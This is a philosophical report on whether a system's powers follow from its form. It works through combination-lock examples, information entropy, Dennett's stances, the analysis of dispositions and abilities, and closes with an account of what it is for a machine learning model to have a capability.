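# Form and powers: whether what an agent can do can be inferred from how it is described

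## Describing a system by its form and by its powers

A description of a system, such as a lock, a brain or a computer program, can give its form or its powers. Its form includes its parts, their arrangement and state, the text of its program and the information it holds. Its powers are what it would do in various circumstances, what it could do and what it tends to do. For a combination lock, "a steel disc with a notch in its rim" describes form, and "opens when someone dials 471" describes a power. People who design, repair or study things often have one kind of description and need the other. An engineer with a drawing wants to know how the machine will behave under load, and an anatomist with a map of nerve cells wants to know what the animal can do.

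Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether a thing's powers follow from its form. Computer scientists, information theorists and researchers studying agents (systems that choose among actions) have since faced versions of the same question.

### Two combination locks

Two combination locks look exactly alike, but only one can be opened with a code. Each has three dials marked 0 to 9, which makes 1,000 possible codes. Behind each dial is a cam, a disc that turns with the dial and is meant to have a notch in its rim. A spring presses a bar against the three rims. When all three notches face the bar, it drops into them and frees the shackle; otherwise the shackle stays shut. In the working lock this happens when the dials read 471. The maker of the other lock forgot to cut the notch in its third cam, so no code opens it.

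Suppose someone has one of these locks and can't see inside it or guess the code. If the lock works, trying 100 different codes opens it with probability 10%. If it is dead, all 100 trials fail, but they would also fail nine times in ten with the working lock, so failure is weak evidence that the lock is dead. If she began by thinking the two locks equally likely, 100 failures lower the probability that hers works only from 50% to about 47%, and 900 failures lower it to about 9%. A single success proves that the lock works, but she would have to try all 1,000 codes to prove that it doesn't. Getting some of the digits right doesn't help her, provided the lock is made well enough that she can't feel when a dial is in the right position. In lines reprinted in a paper on locks at anvilfire, the poet Carew wrote of locks with letters instead of digits that until every letter is known, the lock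 is as secure as if none had been found.

Someone who knows how cams work can identify the lock by looking at its cams for a few seconds, but anyone else would learn very little from them. *Locks, Schlocks, and Poisoned Peas* (Kaufman, 2006) quotes a passage in which Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century natural philosopher, imagined a man who has never seen a lock and who finds the key of a cabinet among wreckage on a beach. The man would see a piece of iron, broader at the ends than in the middle, and even if he measured it precisely, he would never guess that it could open a chest.

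### Form and disposition

A system's form is what it is like, described without saying what it would do. It includes the system's state as well as its layout. Boyle, who traced the qualities of bodies to the size, shape, motion and arrangement of their parts in *The Origin of Forms and Qualities* (1666), illustrated this with a watch. Its ability to tell the time depends on the number, shape and fit of its wheels, but none of these has any effect until the wheels are moving. It is hard to describe form alone in everyday words, because "lock", "key" and "cam" all name a thing partly by its job. Boyle was stricter, describing the first lock ever made, before it had a key, as only "a Piece of Iron contriv'd into such a Shape".

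A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Fragility, for example, is the tendency to shatter when struck. Philosophers call the triggering circumstance (the blow) the stimulus and the resulting behaviour (shattering) the manifestation. For the working lock, the stimulus is a pull on the shackle with the dials at 471, and the manifestation is opening. The three notches are the causal basis of this disposition, the feature of the lock's form that, together with the stimulus, causes the manifestation.

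Dispositions are puzzling because a thing can have one and never show it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) notes that nothing in an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has, and recalls that the philosopher Nelson Goodman found them "ethereal" for this reason. If both locks lie in a drawer for fifty years and then go into a furnace, their histories are the same, yet one of them could have opened. Philosophers dispute whether "it would open if someone dialled 471" fully captures such a disposition. This report uses Locke's word "power" as the general term for dispositions, abilities (powers to succeed at something) and propensities (how strongly a system tends to do something).

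Other fields have their own names for the contrast between form and powers. Metaphysicians speak of categorical and dispositional properties, programmers of a program and its behaviour, and engineers of structure and function. These pairs do not match form and powers exactly. A function is what a thing is for, so a lock that no longer works has the same function as a working one but lacks the power to perform it. A program's behaviour can mean just what it has done so far, whereas its powers include what it would do with inputs it never receives.

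Not everyone accepts that the line between form and powers is sharp. The philosopher Hugh Mellor pointed out that even triangularity, which looks like a pure case of form, seems to imply something about what would happen. If someone correctly counted the corners of a triangular thing, the result would be three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Elizabeth Prior's reply. If "correctly" describes the method of counting and not the result, there could be worlds whose laws of nature make counting always give the wrong number, and a triangle in such a world would still be a triangle. Prior's reply seems good enough to keep the distinction in use. It also shows how much predicting from a shape depends on laws of nature, which are not part of the shape.

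### Describing form as information

An informational description gives a system's form in terms of symbols, probabilities or amounts of information. The string "4, 7, 1" records where the notches lie in the working lock, and the string for the dead lock might be "4, 7, none".

The standard measure of information is entropy. Claude Shannon (1948) developed it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* to deal with reproducing at one place a message chosen at another. The lecture notes *Information & Entropy* derive it from a few requirements. The uncertainty of an event should depend only on its probability *p*, vary continuously with *p*, and never be negative, and the uncertainties of independent events should add. The only formula that fits is −*k* log *p*, where *k* is a positive constant. Counting an event of probability 1/2 as one bit makes this −log₂ *p*. Each dial of the lock has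 ten equally likely digits, which gives log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The three dials add up to 9.97 bits, the same as for a single choice among 1,000 codes.

Entropy is the average of this quantity over all the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability: H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. Someone who thinks all codes equally likely is more uncertain than someone who has heard a rumour that makes 471 as likely as all the others together:

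- All 1,000 codes equally likely: H = log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits.
- 471 has probability 1/2, the other 999 codes share the rest equally: H = 1 + ½ log₂ 999 ≈ 5.98 bits.

The lock is the same in both lines. Entropy is a property of a set of probabilities, which here represent what a person knows about the code.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Let X be which of the two locks someone holds, with even odds, and let Y be whether any of 100 different codes opens it:

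- Before the trials: H(X) = 1 bit.
- After them: H(X|Y) = 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 0.998 ≈ 0.95 bit, so I(X;Y) ≈ 0.05 bit.

The 0.05 in the second line is the chance that the lock opens (one half times one tenth), which would leave no uncertainty. The 0.998 is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains after 100 failures. A hundred trials therefore yield about a twentieth of a bit, while seeing the third cam yields the whole bit.

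### Three ways of predicting the same system

People predict a great deal about what things will do, though they rarely work it out from a thing's form in full detail. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguished three strategies for making predictions, which he called stances.

In the physical stance, one predicts a system's behavior by determining what it is made of and what is acting on it, down to the microscopic level if necessary, and applying the laws of physics. A chemist predicts how an exotic material will behave this way, and a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Dennett wrote that the strategy is not always available in practice, and that it is "a dogma of the physical sciences" that it works in principle.

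In the design stance, the predictor ignores the physical details, assumes that the thing has a certain design and expects it to behave as designed. Almost anyone can glance at an alarm clock and say when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight. A finer prediction requires a less abstract description of the design, such as one that specifies the gears but not the metal they are made of. The stance works only for designed behaviour. Dennett wrote that to know what the clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium, one has to go back to physics.

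A predictor who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs the agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. The prediction is that the agent will act on its beliefs to further its goals.

All three stances apply to a computer that plays chess. Predicting its moves from its physical state would be a "prodigious" task but possible in principle, according to Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*. A programmer who understands the software can predict them from the design. An opponent can predict them without knowing the physical state or the design. In Dennett's example, he expects the machine to leave his knight alone because it "knows" that taking it leads to the loss of a rook and does not want that. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's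 argument, applies the stances to a housekeeping robot. The physical stance models the robot's literal gears, the design stance its processor, memory or user interface, and the intentional stance its beliefs and goals.

The stances give different answers about the two locks. Applying the physical stance to the cams correctly predicts how both locks behave. Using the design stance means assuming that the maker built each lock properly, which leads to the prediction that each opens on some code. That prediction is wrong for the dead lock. The intentional stance adds nothing, because attributing beliefs to the locks would not make their behavior easier to predict.

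Strictly, only the physical stance starts from form. The design stance starts from an assumption about what the thing is supposed to do, and the intentional stance from what a rational agent would do in its position, so both assume some powers in order to infer others. Dennett went further and held that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. He described the opposite view as likening a belief to a virus, an internal fact that enough physiology would uncover. His own account ties belief much more closely to a system's powers than to its form. He imagined Martians who could predict human affairs particle by particle without ever treating a person as having beliefs. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* concludes that such Martians would miss a real pattern in people's behaviour. If that is right, someone could derive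 every movement a system will make and still lack a useful description of what it can do.

### Three questions that come apart

Whether powers can be inferred from form is really three questions. The first is whether form determines powers, so that two systems alike in form could not differ in what they would do. The second is whether there is a procedure for deriving the powers from a description of the form. The third is whether anyone can actually carry out that procedure.

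The two locks look the same but differ in what they can do, so outward form does not determine their powers. Once the description includes the cams, it is hard to see what else could make a difference. David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that two things are disposed alike if they are exact duplicates in their intrinsic properties (those a thing has by itself, whatever surrounds it) and are subject to the same laws of nature. He needed the clause about laws because a lock with the same notches would hold nothing shut under laws that made steel as soft as butter.

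Some of an object's powers, though, seem to involve other objects. Boyle wrote that once the first smith had made a key to fit his lock, the lock and the key each gained "a new Capacity", although each remained the same piece of iron in the same shape. Kaufman reads Boyle literally, as holding that a body has a quality of this kind only if something it could act on, or that could act on it, actually exists, even if that thing is hundreds of miles away. In Sydney Shoemaker's example, the key to his front door loses its power to open that door when someone changes the lock. One can answer that the key keeps a power to open locks of a certain type, which is the only power it ever had. It is less clear whether that answer works for every such case, so whether form determines powers may depend on how much of the surroundings the description includes.

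A procedure for finding a lock's code is easy to state. If any cam has no notch, no code opens the lock. Otherwise, the code consists of the digit each dial shows when its cam's notch faces the bar. For the working lock, the code is 471.

The lock's cams could be replaced by a computer that has as much memory as it needs and releases the shackle if its program ever finishes running. The program and the machine would still determine whether the lock will open, but it has been proved in the theory of computation that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program. A system's form can therefore determine what the system can do even when no general method can infer this from the form.

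Even where a procedure exists, someone has to be able to follow it. The owner of a sealed lock cannot see the cams, and the man who found Boyle's key on the beach would not understand them. The time and effort required also matter. If the lock has twelve dials instead of three, reading the cams takes four times as long, but the number of codes rises to a trillion, and trying them all at one a second would take more than 31,000 years. By contrast, working out the chess computer's moves from the physical state of its circuits is an enormous task, while an afternoon of games gives a fair idea of how well it plays, at least against the sort of opponent it has met.

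## What it takes to have a disposition

To derive a lock's powers from its cams, we need to know what it means for a lock to have a power. Philosophers have spent decades trying to work out what must be true of a lock for a plain-sounding statement like "This lock is disposed to open at 471" to hold.

### The simple conditional analysis

The natural first attempt is the simple conditional analysis, on which x is disposed to M when S if and only if x would M if S occurred, where S is the stimulus and M is the manifestation. For example, a glass is disposed to break when hit if and only if it would break if it were hit. The working lock is disposed to open at 471 (short for "when someone pulls the shackle with the dials at 471") if and only if it would open if someone did that.

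The word "would" matters here because the "if" of elementary logic makes "if S, then M" true whenever S doesn't happen. Read that way, a lock that nobody ever touches counts as opening on every code, even if it has no notches. Rudolf Carnap tried to use only this "if" in the 1930s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he avoided the problem by applying his rule for "soluble" only to things that someone puts into water, so the rule didn't settle whether sugar that stays dry is soluble. Later philosophers turned to counterfactual conditionals, which are about what would happen if S occurred. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (2011), gives the standard account of when they are true: M has to happen in all the closest possible worlds where S does, meaning those that otherwise differ least from the actual one.

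### Finks, masks and mimics

In 1994 C. B. Martin published a counterexample to the simple analysis that had circulated among philosophers for years. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin's "electro-fink" is a device attached to a dead wire that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so the simple analysis implies that it is already live, although it is dead. The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor touches it. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if its own stimulus would make it vanish.

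Suppose an injector beside the working lock is set to fill the third notch with quick-setting resin as soon as someone pulls the shackle at 471. The bar would never drop. But until someone tries the code, this lock has the same three notches as any other of its make, and it seems just as disposed to open. The dead lock can have the opposite kind of fink, a cutter that makes the missing notch during the pull. It would then open at 471, although before the pull it has only two notches and isn't disposed to open.

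One objection is that if the injector takes any time to work, the lock briefly has both its notches and its stimulus, so it should open. If the injector takes no time, the example may be too fantastic to trust. Lewis answered in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that many dispositions take time to produce their effects, so a fink only has to act before they finish. A circuit-breaker lets some current through but cuts it off before it can electrocute anyone. Likewise, the lock's bar takes a fraction of a second to drop, and the resin has to be faster than that.

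A mask blocks a disposition's manifestation without removing the disposition. Mark Johnston's 1992 example was a fragile glass in packing material. The glass would survive a blow but remain just as fragile. Alexander Bird, who discussed such cases in 1998, called the interfering factor an antidote, after the remedy that keeps a poison from killing. A clamp fixed over the shackle would mask the working lock's disposition. At 471 the bar would still drop into the three notches, but the shackle couldn't move.

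A mimic makes a thing behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. Lewis gave an example that he credited to Daniel Nolan. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man called the Hater of Styrofoam tears apart any dish he hears making it. A dish struck within his earshot would end up broken, but hardly anyone would call it fragile. The dead lock has a mimic if a guard watches the dials and cuts the shackle whenever someone pulls it with the dials set to 471.

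According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by rejecting these verdicts. They hold that a packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck. It has a different disposition, to break when struck without packing, and the corresponding conditional is true. The drawback of this view is that people can change what a glass is disposed to do without altering the glass.

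Lewis found this consequence unacceptable. He imagined a sorcerer who watches over one fragile glass and will cast a spell to save it if anything hits it. The glass is an exact duplicate of unprotected ones from the same production line, which are disposed to break. By Lewis's principle that duplicates are disposed alike, the protected glass must be disposed to break too. Lewis granted that this principle and the simple analysis are both plausible, but judged the principle stronger. The choice matters for inferring powers from form, because if Choi and Gundersen are right, no description of a glass alone could settle whether it is disposed to break when hit.

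### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis kept a conditional but built it around the causal basis. On his reformed analysis, x is disposed at a time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has at t some property B that meets four conditions:

1. B is intrinsic to x. Lewis illustrated this with Willie, a weakling and pacifist with a very big brother who is neither. Anyone who picks on Willie comes to grief, but the disposition responsible is the brother's, because it rests on what the brother is like.
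2. The conditional supposes that x undergoes s and also keeps B for as long as r takes to come about. This takes care of finks that remove a disposition. If the working lock underwent the pull and kept its third notch, it would open, so it has the disposition even with the injector beside it.
3. Under that supposition, s and x's having B would jointly cause r. Otherwise B could be any irrelevant property that the lock keeps, such as its colour, and a dead lock beside a cutter would qualify.
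4. They would be a complete cause as far as x's intrinsic properties go. The dead lock already has two notches, and if the cutter added a third, those two would be part of the cause of its opening. They would not be the lock's whole contribution, so the dead lock doesn't qualify.

Lewis rejected the simpler supposition that nothing intrinsic to x changes at all, because it holds too much fixed. If a glass's intrinsic character stayed the same under a blow, the glass could not bend or vibrate, so it would not break. Under the same constraint, a lock could not drop its bar.

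B is a feature of x's form, so on this analysis a statement about a disposition is already partly a statement about form. It requires only that x have some such feature, without specifying which one. Lewis noted that different fragile things may have different causal bases. He relied on an argument by Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson that every disposition has a causal basis, and left open whether such a basis might itself be a power.

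The table compares the two analyses on the lock. The second column gives the verdict most people would reach by looking at the notches.

| Case | Disposed to open at 471? | Simple analysis | Lewis's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working lock with injector (fink) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dead lock with cutter (fink) | No | Yes | No |
| Working lock with clamp (mask) | Yes | No | No |
| Dead lock with guard (mimic) | No | Yes | Yes |

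Lewis's analysis fails in the last two rows because neither the clamp nor the guard interferes with a causal basis. The clamped lock would keep its notches throughout and still not open. The guard reads the numbers on the dials, so the dead lock's own markings and the softness of its shackle would, together with the pull, cause it to open.

Lewis replied that such cases show how particular words work. A poison, strictly speaking, is disposed to kill those who take it *without its antidote*, and a fragile thing is disposed to break by a certain direct and standard process, which excludes being broken by the Hater of Styrofoam. Other words, such as "lethal", carry no such restriction, since everybody calls HIV a lethal virus even though it kills by weakening the body's defences against other pathogens.

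The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lewis's reply to masks is hard to reconcile with his argument about the sorcerer. Suppose a packed glass is disposed only to break when struck *without packing*. An unpacked duplicate is surely disposed to break when struck, so the two glasses have the same intrinsic properties but different dispositions, which Lewis had ruled out. Busck Gundersen (2017) assessed several strategies for rescuing Lewis's analysis from masks and mimics and concluded that none succeeds, because some fail outright and the others threaten to make Lewis's amendments redundant.

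Anyone who adds "under normal conditions" to the conditional has to say what normal conditions are. If they are just the conditions in which nothing stops the glass from breaking, the analysis comes close to the empty claim that the glass would break unless it didn't.

### Degrees of fragility

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman gave up the assumption that each disposition goes with a single conditional. In *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), they listed five problems that remain even for analyses designed to handle finks and masks. One is the problem of Achilles' heels. Their example, as Vetter describes it, is a very sturdy concrete block that would fall apart if it landed on one particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. If "fragile" meant "would break in a drop of exactly this kind", the block would be fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass may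 survive one exact kind of drop and still be as fragile as any other. Comparisons are another problem, because one glass can be more fragile than another, whereas a conditional is either true or false.

On their proposal, x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is one specific way for the stimulus C to occur, such as a drop from exactly one metre onto a surface of a certain hardness. The suitable proportion depends partly on the speaker's context. x is more disposed than y to M when C if x would M in a greater proportion of C-cases than y would.

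Two invented glasses, a wine glass and a tumbler, can each be dropped in thirty ways, from every multiple of 10 centimetres up to 100, onto stone, wood or carpet. The wine glass breaks on stone from every height, on wood from 30 centimetres up and on carpet from 80 centimetres up. The tumbler breaks on stone from 50 centimetres up, on wood from 80 centimetres up and never on carpet. The tumbler also has an Achilles' heel, because a drop of exactly 20 centimetres onto wood lands it on a flaw in its rim and breaks it.

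| | Stone | Wood | Carpet | All drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Tumbler | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 30 (33%) |

The wine glass is more fragile than the tumbler, but no single conditional would reliably show this. Both would break if dropped one metre onto stone, and only the tumbler would break if dropped 20 centimetres onto wood. Masks, such as packing, need no special treatment. A packed wine glass is still fragile because the cases that count include many drops without packing.

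The result depends on which cases count. If only drops onto stone from 50 centimetres or more count, each glass breaks in all six, so the glasses are equally fragile. The result also depends on how the stimulus is described. The working lock opens in nearly every case in which someone pulls the shackle with the code set to 471, but if the stimulus is any pull on the shackle, with every code equally likely, it opens in one case in a thousand.

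Real drops can be from any height, not just ten of them, so there are infinitely many cases, which makes proportions hard to define. Suppose a glass breaks in any drop of more than 25 centimetres. Among drops of up to a metre, it breaks in 75% of cases if they are measured by height. But speed on impact increases with the square root of the height, so a drop of 25 centimetres already reaches half the speed of a one-metre drop. Measured by speed, the same glass breaks in only 50% of cases. The proportion therefore depends on which measure someone chooses, and the meaning of "fragile" doesn't determine that choice.

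Chance causes a different difficulty. Vetter imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking each time it is dropped. If there is no kind of drop in which the object *would* break, the proportion of cases in which it would break is zero, yet the object is surely fragile. She therefore treats each case as an entire possible course of events, centred on the object and the drop. In each case the object either breaks or doesn't, and it breaks in about 99% of them.

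### One disposition, many conditionals

"Fragile" names neither a stimulus nor a manifestation, so Lewis split the analysis into two steps. The first turns "fragile" into something explicit, such as "disposed to break when something hits it", and the second analyses the explicit version. The first step is difficult because a fragile thing may break when it is twisted or shaken as well as when it is hit, and it may shatter, crack or, if it is a house of cards, collapse. Philosophers call a disposition multi-track if it links several stimuli with several manifestations.

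Electric charge is the clearest example. By Coulomb's law, the force on an electron at a distance d from a charge q is proportional to q/d², so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Each combination of q and d is a different stimulus, and the resulting forces are different manifestations. The disposition therefore corresponds to infinitely many conditionals, all of which follow from Coulomb's law.

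Not every variation of this sort makes a disposition multi-track. If one speaker uses "poisonous" to mean poisonous to humans and another uses it to mean poisonous to dogs, they are talking about two different dispositions. Most metaphysicians think that some dispositions are multi-track, but E. J. Lowe denied that any are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vetter draws a more radical conclusion from the variety of stimuli and defines dispositions without a stimulus. On her view, to be fragile is to be able to break, and a thing is fragile if it breaks in a large enough share of the relevant cases. This makes dispositions similar to abilities, which some philosophers have also tried to define by conditionals.

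### Defining minds by what they would do

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind define mental states by their causal roles. Pain, for instance, might be the state that bodily damage produces and that leads to wincing and a wish for relief. A full functionalist theory would link all mental states to inputs, outputs and one another. Koons and Pruss argue in *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?* that examples like Martin's refute the theory if these links are conditionals.

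Koons and Pruss imagine a woman with a bomb strapped to her that will go off if part of her mind is in a certain state and receives a certain input. The combination never occurs. Functionalism requires that, if it did occur, she would move on to the next mental state. She would die instead, but an unexploded bomb doesn't deprive anyone of a mind. Adding "provided she survives" doesn't solve the problem, because the same difficulty arises in a case they borrow from Harry Frankfurt, where nobody would die. A manipulator wants his subject to follow a script and would step in at the first sign of a departure from it. She follows the script unprompted, so he never acts. Her mental states are intact, but her next state would be the scripted one whatever state she was in now. The functionalist can't exclude outside interference to avoid these cases, since a fatal disease can replace the bomb and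 a brain disorder can replace the manipulator.

Koons and Pruss infer that functionalists must define mental states by what they *normally* lead to, and they ask what makes a transition normal. They argue that normal can't mean likely, because a visual subsystem is still a visual subsystem even if an injury stops it from ever doing what it should. They also reject the view that a structure's normal functions are those for which natural selection favoured it. On that view, the first animal with the neural structures responsible for consciousness would not have been conscious, though its offspring with the same structures would have been. That leaves them with the Aristotelian view that things have natures that include powers directed towards particular outcomes.

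A functionalist can accept the bomb case but resist this conclusion by using Lewis's second condition. The woman's brain has some property that, if it lasted long enough, would join with the input to produce the next mental state. The bomb is a fink because it would destroy that property, and Lewis designed his analysis to handle finks. The same answer works for the manipulator if he would intervene by changing the property. If he would leave it intact and block its effects, he is a mask, and the functionalist needs something like Manley and Wasserman's proportions, which would count the many cases in which no manipulator is present.

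Disorders inside the brain are a harder case for the functionalist, who has to treat the disorder as separate from the mechanism it would disrupt, much as Lewis separated Willie from his brother. Koons and Pruss hold that the distinction between internal and external causes breaks down in such cases. Their strongest evidence seems to be injury rather than finks. When an injury has destroyed the causal basis, there is nothing left to hold fixed, and we need some idea of what the remaining part is for to call it a damaged visual subsystem. The functionalist's reply also defines a mind partly by an internal property. This is a small drawback, since the property can differ from one system to another, as it does among fragile things.

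### What a dispositional claim commits its speaker to

Someone who calls a lock disposed to open at 471 makes a claim about the lock as it is now. If Lewis is right, her claim implies that the lock has some feature that would make it open, given the pull and enough time. On Manley and Wasserman's account, it implies that the lock would open in a suitable share of the relevant cases. She need not know what the feature is, and she isn't predicting that anyone will ever dial the code. Her claim can also be true while a clamp keeps the lock shut, unless Choi and Gundersen are right about masks.

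No finite record of behaviour entails that something has a disposition. Suppose a log shows that someone pulled a lock's shackle on fifty different days with the combination set to 471, and that the lock opened every time. A working lock would produce that log, but so would a dead lock whose guard cut the shackle each time and fitted a new one overnight. We can infer from a single opening that the lock works only if we assume that there are just two kinds of lock and that nothing interferes. Fifty failures would be equally inconclusive, because they fit both a dead lock and a working lock held shut by a clamp.

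A longer log that also covered guards and clamps would rule out these particular stories, but it would still cover only the trials that took place. The claim that the lock works also concerns trials that nobody made, such as those in colder weather or with a harder pull. For any finite list of trials, one can describe a lock that behaves like the working lock in all of them and differently in the rest. Fifty openings do make it very likely that the lock works, but that inference relies on the rarity of guards who carry bolt cutters and spare shackles, which no log of what the lock did would include.

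## Abilities, capabilities and propensities

An ability, such as being able to swim across a river, is a power to succeed. Dispositions such as fragility are different, because a glass that breaks hasn't succeeded at anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), an ability must also connect an agent with an action. By that standard, speaking French is an ability but understanding it isn't, because understanding a sentence is not usually an action.

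People can have an ability without the matching disposition, and vice versa. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, describe someone who can dance a samba while reciting the alphabet but has no tendency to do so. Many people tend to miss their first deadlines, but we wouldn't call that an ability. A person's usual behavior can therefore be a poor guide to her abilities.

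### Succeeding if one tries

On the traditional analysis, which G. E. Moore put forward in 1912, someone has the ability to do A if and only if she would do A if she tried. This is the simple conditional analysis of dispositions with trying as the stimulus. It explains why a person sitting on the riverbank has the ability to swim, and it gives roughly the right answer in most everyday cases.

Keith Lehrer published a counterexample in 1968. Someone offers him a bowl of candy that contains small red sugar balls, and he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would take it. But he can't bring himself to choose to, so he is unable to touch one. The conditional is true because it describes a situation in which the aversion no longer stops him from choosing.

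Anthony Kenny describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life. Kenny used the example to show that doing something doesn't prove that one is able to do it, but it is also a problem for the conditional analysis of ability. On the standard account of counterfactuals, if someone actually tries, the closest possible world in which he tries is the actual one. At the moment of the lucky throw, "he would hit the bull if he tried" is therefore true, and the analysis implies that he has an ability he lacks. For the same reason, it implies that a good golfer is unable to make an easy putt whenever she happens to miss one.

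Romy Jaster's own analysis avoids both mistakes by counting cases, as Manley and Wasserman did for dispositions. On a simplified version, someone has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. The golfer, who sinks most easy putts, therefore has the ability, and the darts player, who misses nearly every throw, lacks it. It is hard to say how high the proportion must be. Vetter and Jaster point out that Usain Bolt had the ability to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although he almost always failed when he tried. Kenny himself thought one performance might be enough to establish an ability to push one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. This seems to differ from the bull's-eye case because of luck, since a bad player who throws thousands of darts will probably hit the bull eventually, but nobody crosses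 Niagara that way by accident.

Counting cases doesn't solve the problem in Lehrer's example, since the agent would take the red candy in every situation in which he intended to. Michael Fara, who analyses abilities as dispositions to do something when one tries to, answers that a thing can't have a disposition if the stimulus for that disposition is impossible for it, so a rubber ball nailed to a wall isn't disposed to bounce when dropped. Randolph Clarke objects that this makes a ball's bounciness depend on whether it is nailed down.

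Vetter and Jaster think that abilities differ from dispositions. They imagine Betty, whose coma prevents her from having any mental states but leaves intact every mechanism that would take her from one to the next. If she began to add 279 and 315, she would reach 594. She has kept all the relevant dispositions, yet in one good sense she can't do the sum, because she can't start it. To show what Betty can do, a description would therefore have to cover whatever produces her attempts as well as the mechanism that turns them into results.

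Mandelkern and colleagues proposed an amendment in 2017, under which someone is able to do A if some action is practically available to her and she would do A if she tried that action. Choosing a red sugar ball isn't available to Lehrer's agent, so he lacks the ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the amendment leaves "practically available" unexplained, and the phrase comes close to meaning "something she is able to do".

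### General and specific ability

A trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving. If she is miles from a court without a racquet, she lacks the specific ability but keeps the general one, which comes from training and practice. A defender of the conditional analysis can use this distinction to explain the missed putt by saying that the golfer lacked the specific ability to make that putt but had the general ability to make putts like it. Vetter and Jaster point out that this explanation has an odd consequence. If someone tries to pick up a coin and lets it slip, she must have lacked the specific ability to pick it up, and the same would be true of anyone who ever tried something and failed.

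General ability can survive obstacles much as a disposition survives a mask. A gymnast on a rocking boat still has the general ability to do handstands, even if she can't do one there. Kadri Vihvelin instead distinguishes narrow abilities from wide ones. Narrow abilities depend only on a person's internal constitution, so exact duplicates under the same laws of nature share them, while wide abilities also depend on the surroundings. A drunk gymnast has temporarily lost the narrow ability to do a handstand, but not the general one. A description of the agent alone could at best settle which narrow abilities the agent has.

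An outcome can be possible for a person even if they cannot bring it about at will. Kenny noted that, given a pack of cards, he could pick out on request a card that was either red or black, but he could not pick out a red one on request, or a black one. Drawing a red card was possible for him, and so was drawing a black one, but he could not control which he drew.

### Judging performance without intentions

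These analyses suit people, who can intend and try to do things. *Mental Capabilities*, by Merrell, Limbaugh and colleagues, describes a broader class, capabilities, which includes the powers of artefacts. It defines a capability as a disposition whose exercise can be better or worse, because it normally benefits some organism or group. The paper reserves "ability" for a capability that its bearer exercises on purpose, and "function" for one that is the reason its bearer exists.

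A car is disposed to make engine noise, but being louder doesn't in itself make a car better. If someone uses the noise to scare away raccoons, the car has a raccoon-scaring capability, and louder cars have more of it. The engine determines how much noise the car makes, but a drawing of the engine wouldn't show whether the noise counts as a capability, because that depends on whether someone has a use for it.

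If a language model has no intentions, it can have capabilities in this sense but not abilities. The definition gives a standard for judging the model's performance but doesn't specify how often, or in what conditions, the model must perform well.

### What it takes for a model to be able to do something

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin address both questions by adapting the conditional analysis. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They use large language models as their example and treat them as non-agents, though the account does not depend on that.

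The core of a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or parts of words) and scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with this function, which is fixed by the model's architecture and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They count everything else as background conditions, including the software that splits text into tokens, the rule for choosing a token from the scores, the wording of the prompt and any filters on the output. They regard this boundary as largely a convention. If evaluators never vary some feature, it makes sense to count it as part of the model.

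An evaluator also has to decide what counts as doing the thing. For adding two-digit numbers, the queries could be pairs of such numbers, and success would be giving their sum. With these choices made, the definition reads as follows:

*A model is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which this conditional reliably holds across queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds in doing X.*

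The "if" clause stands in for trying, but it requires no intention or effort. Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test in which changes to the input that matter for X should change the output, and other changes should not. Suppose a model answers "57" when someone asks for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, while asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to always output 57 also answers the original question correctly, but it fails the test when 23 becomes 24.

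This clause is meant to exclude success by coincidence, which happens with real models. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT, an early language model, relied largely on shortcuts to score well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT's performance dropped on examples they wrote so that the shortcuts would fail. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so its answers to them were weak evidence that it could reason about causes.

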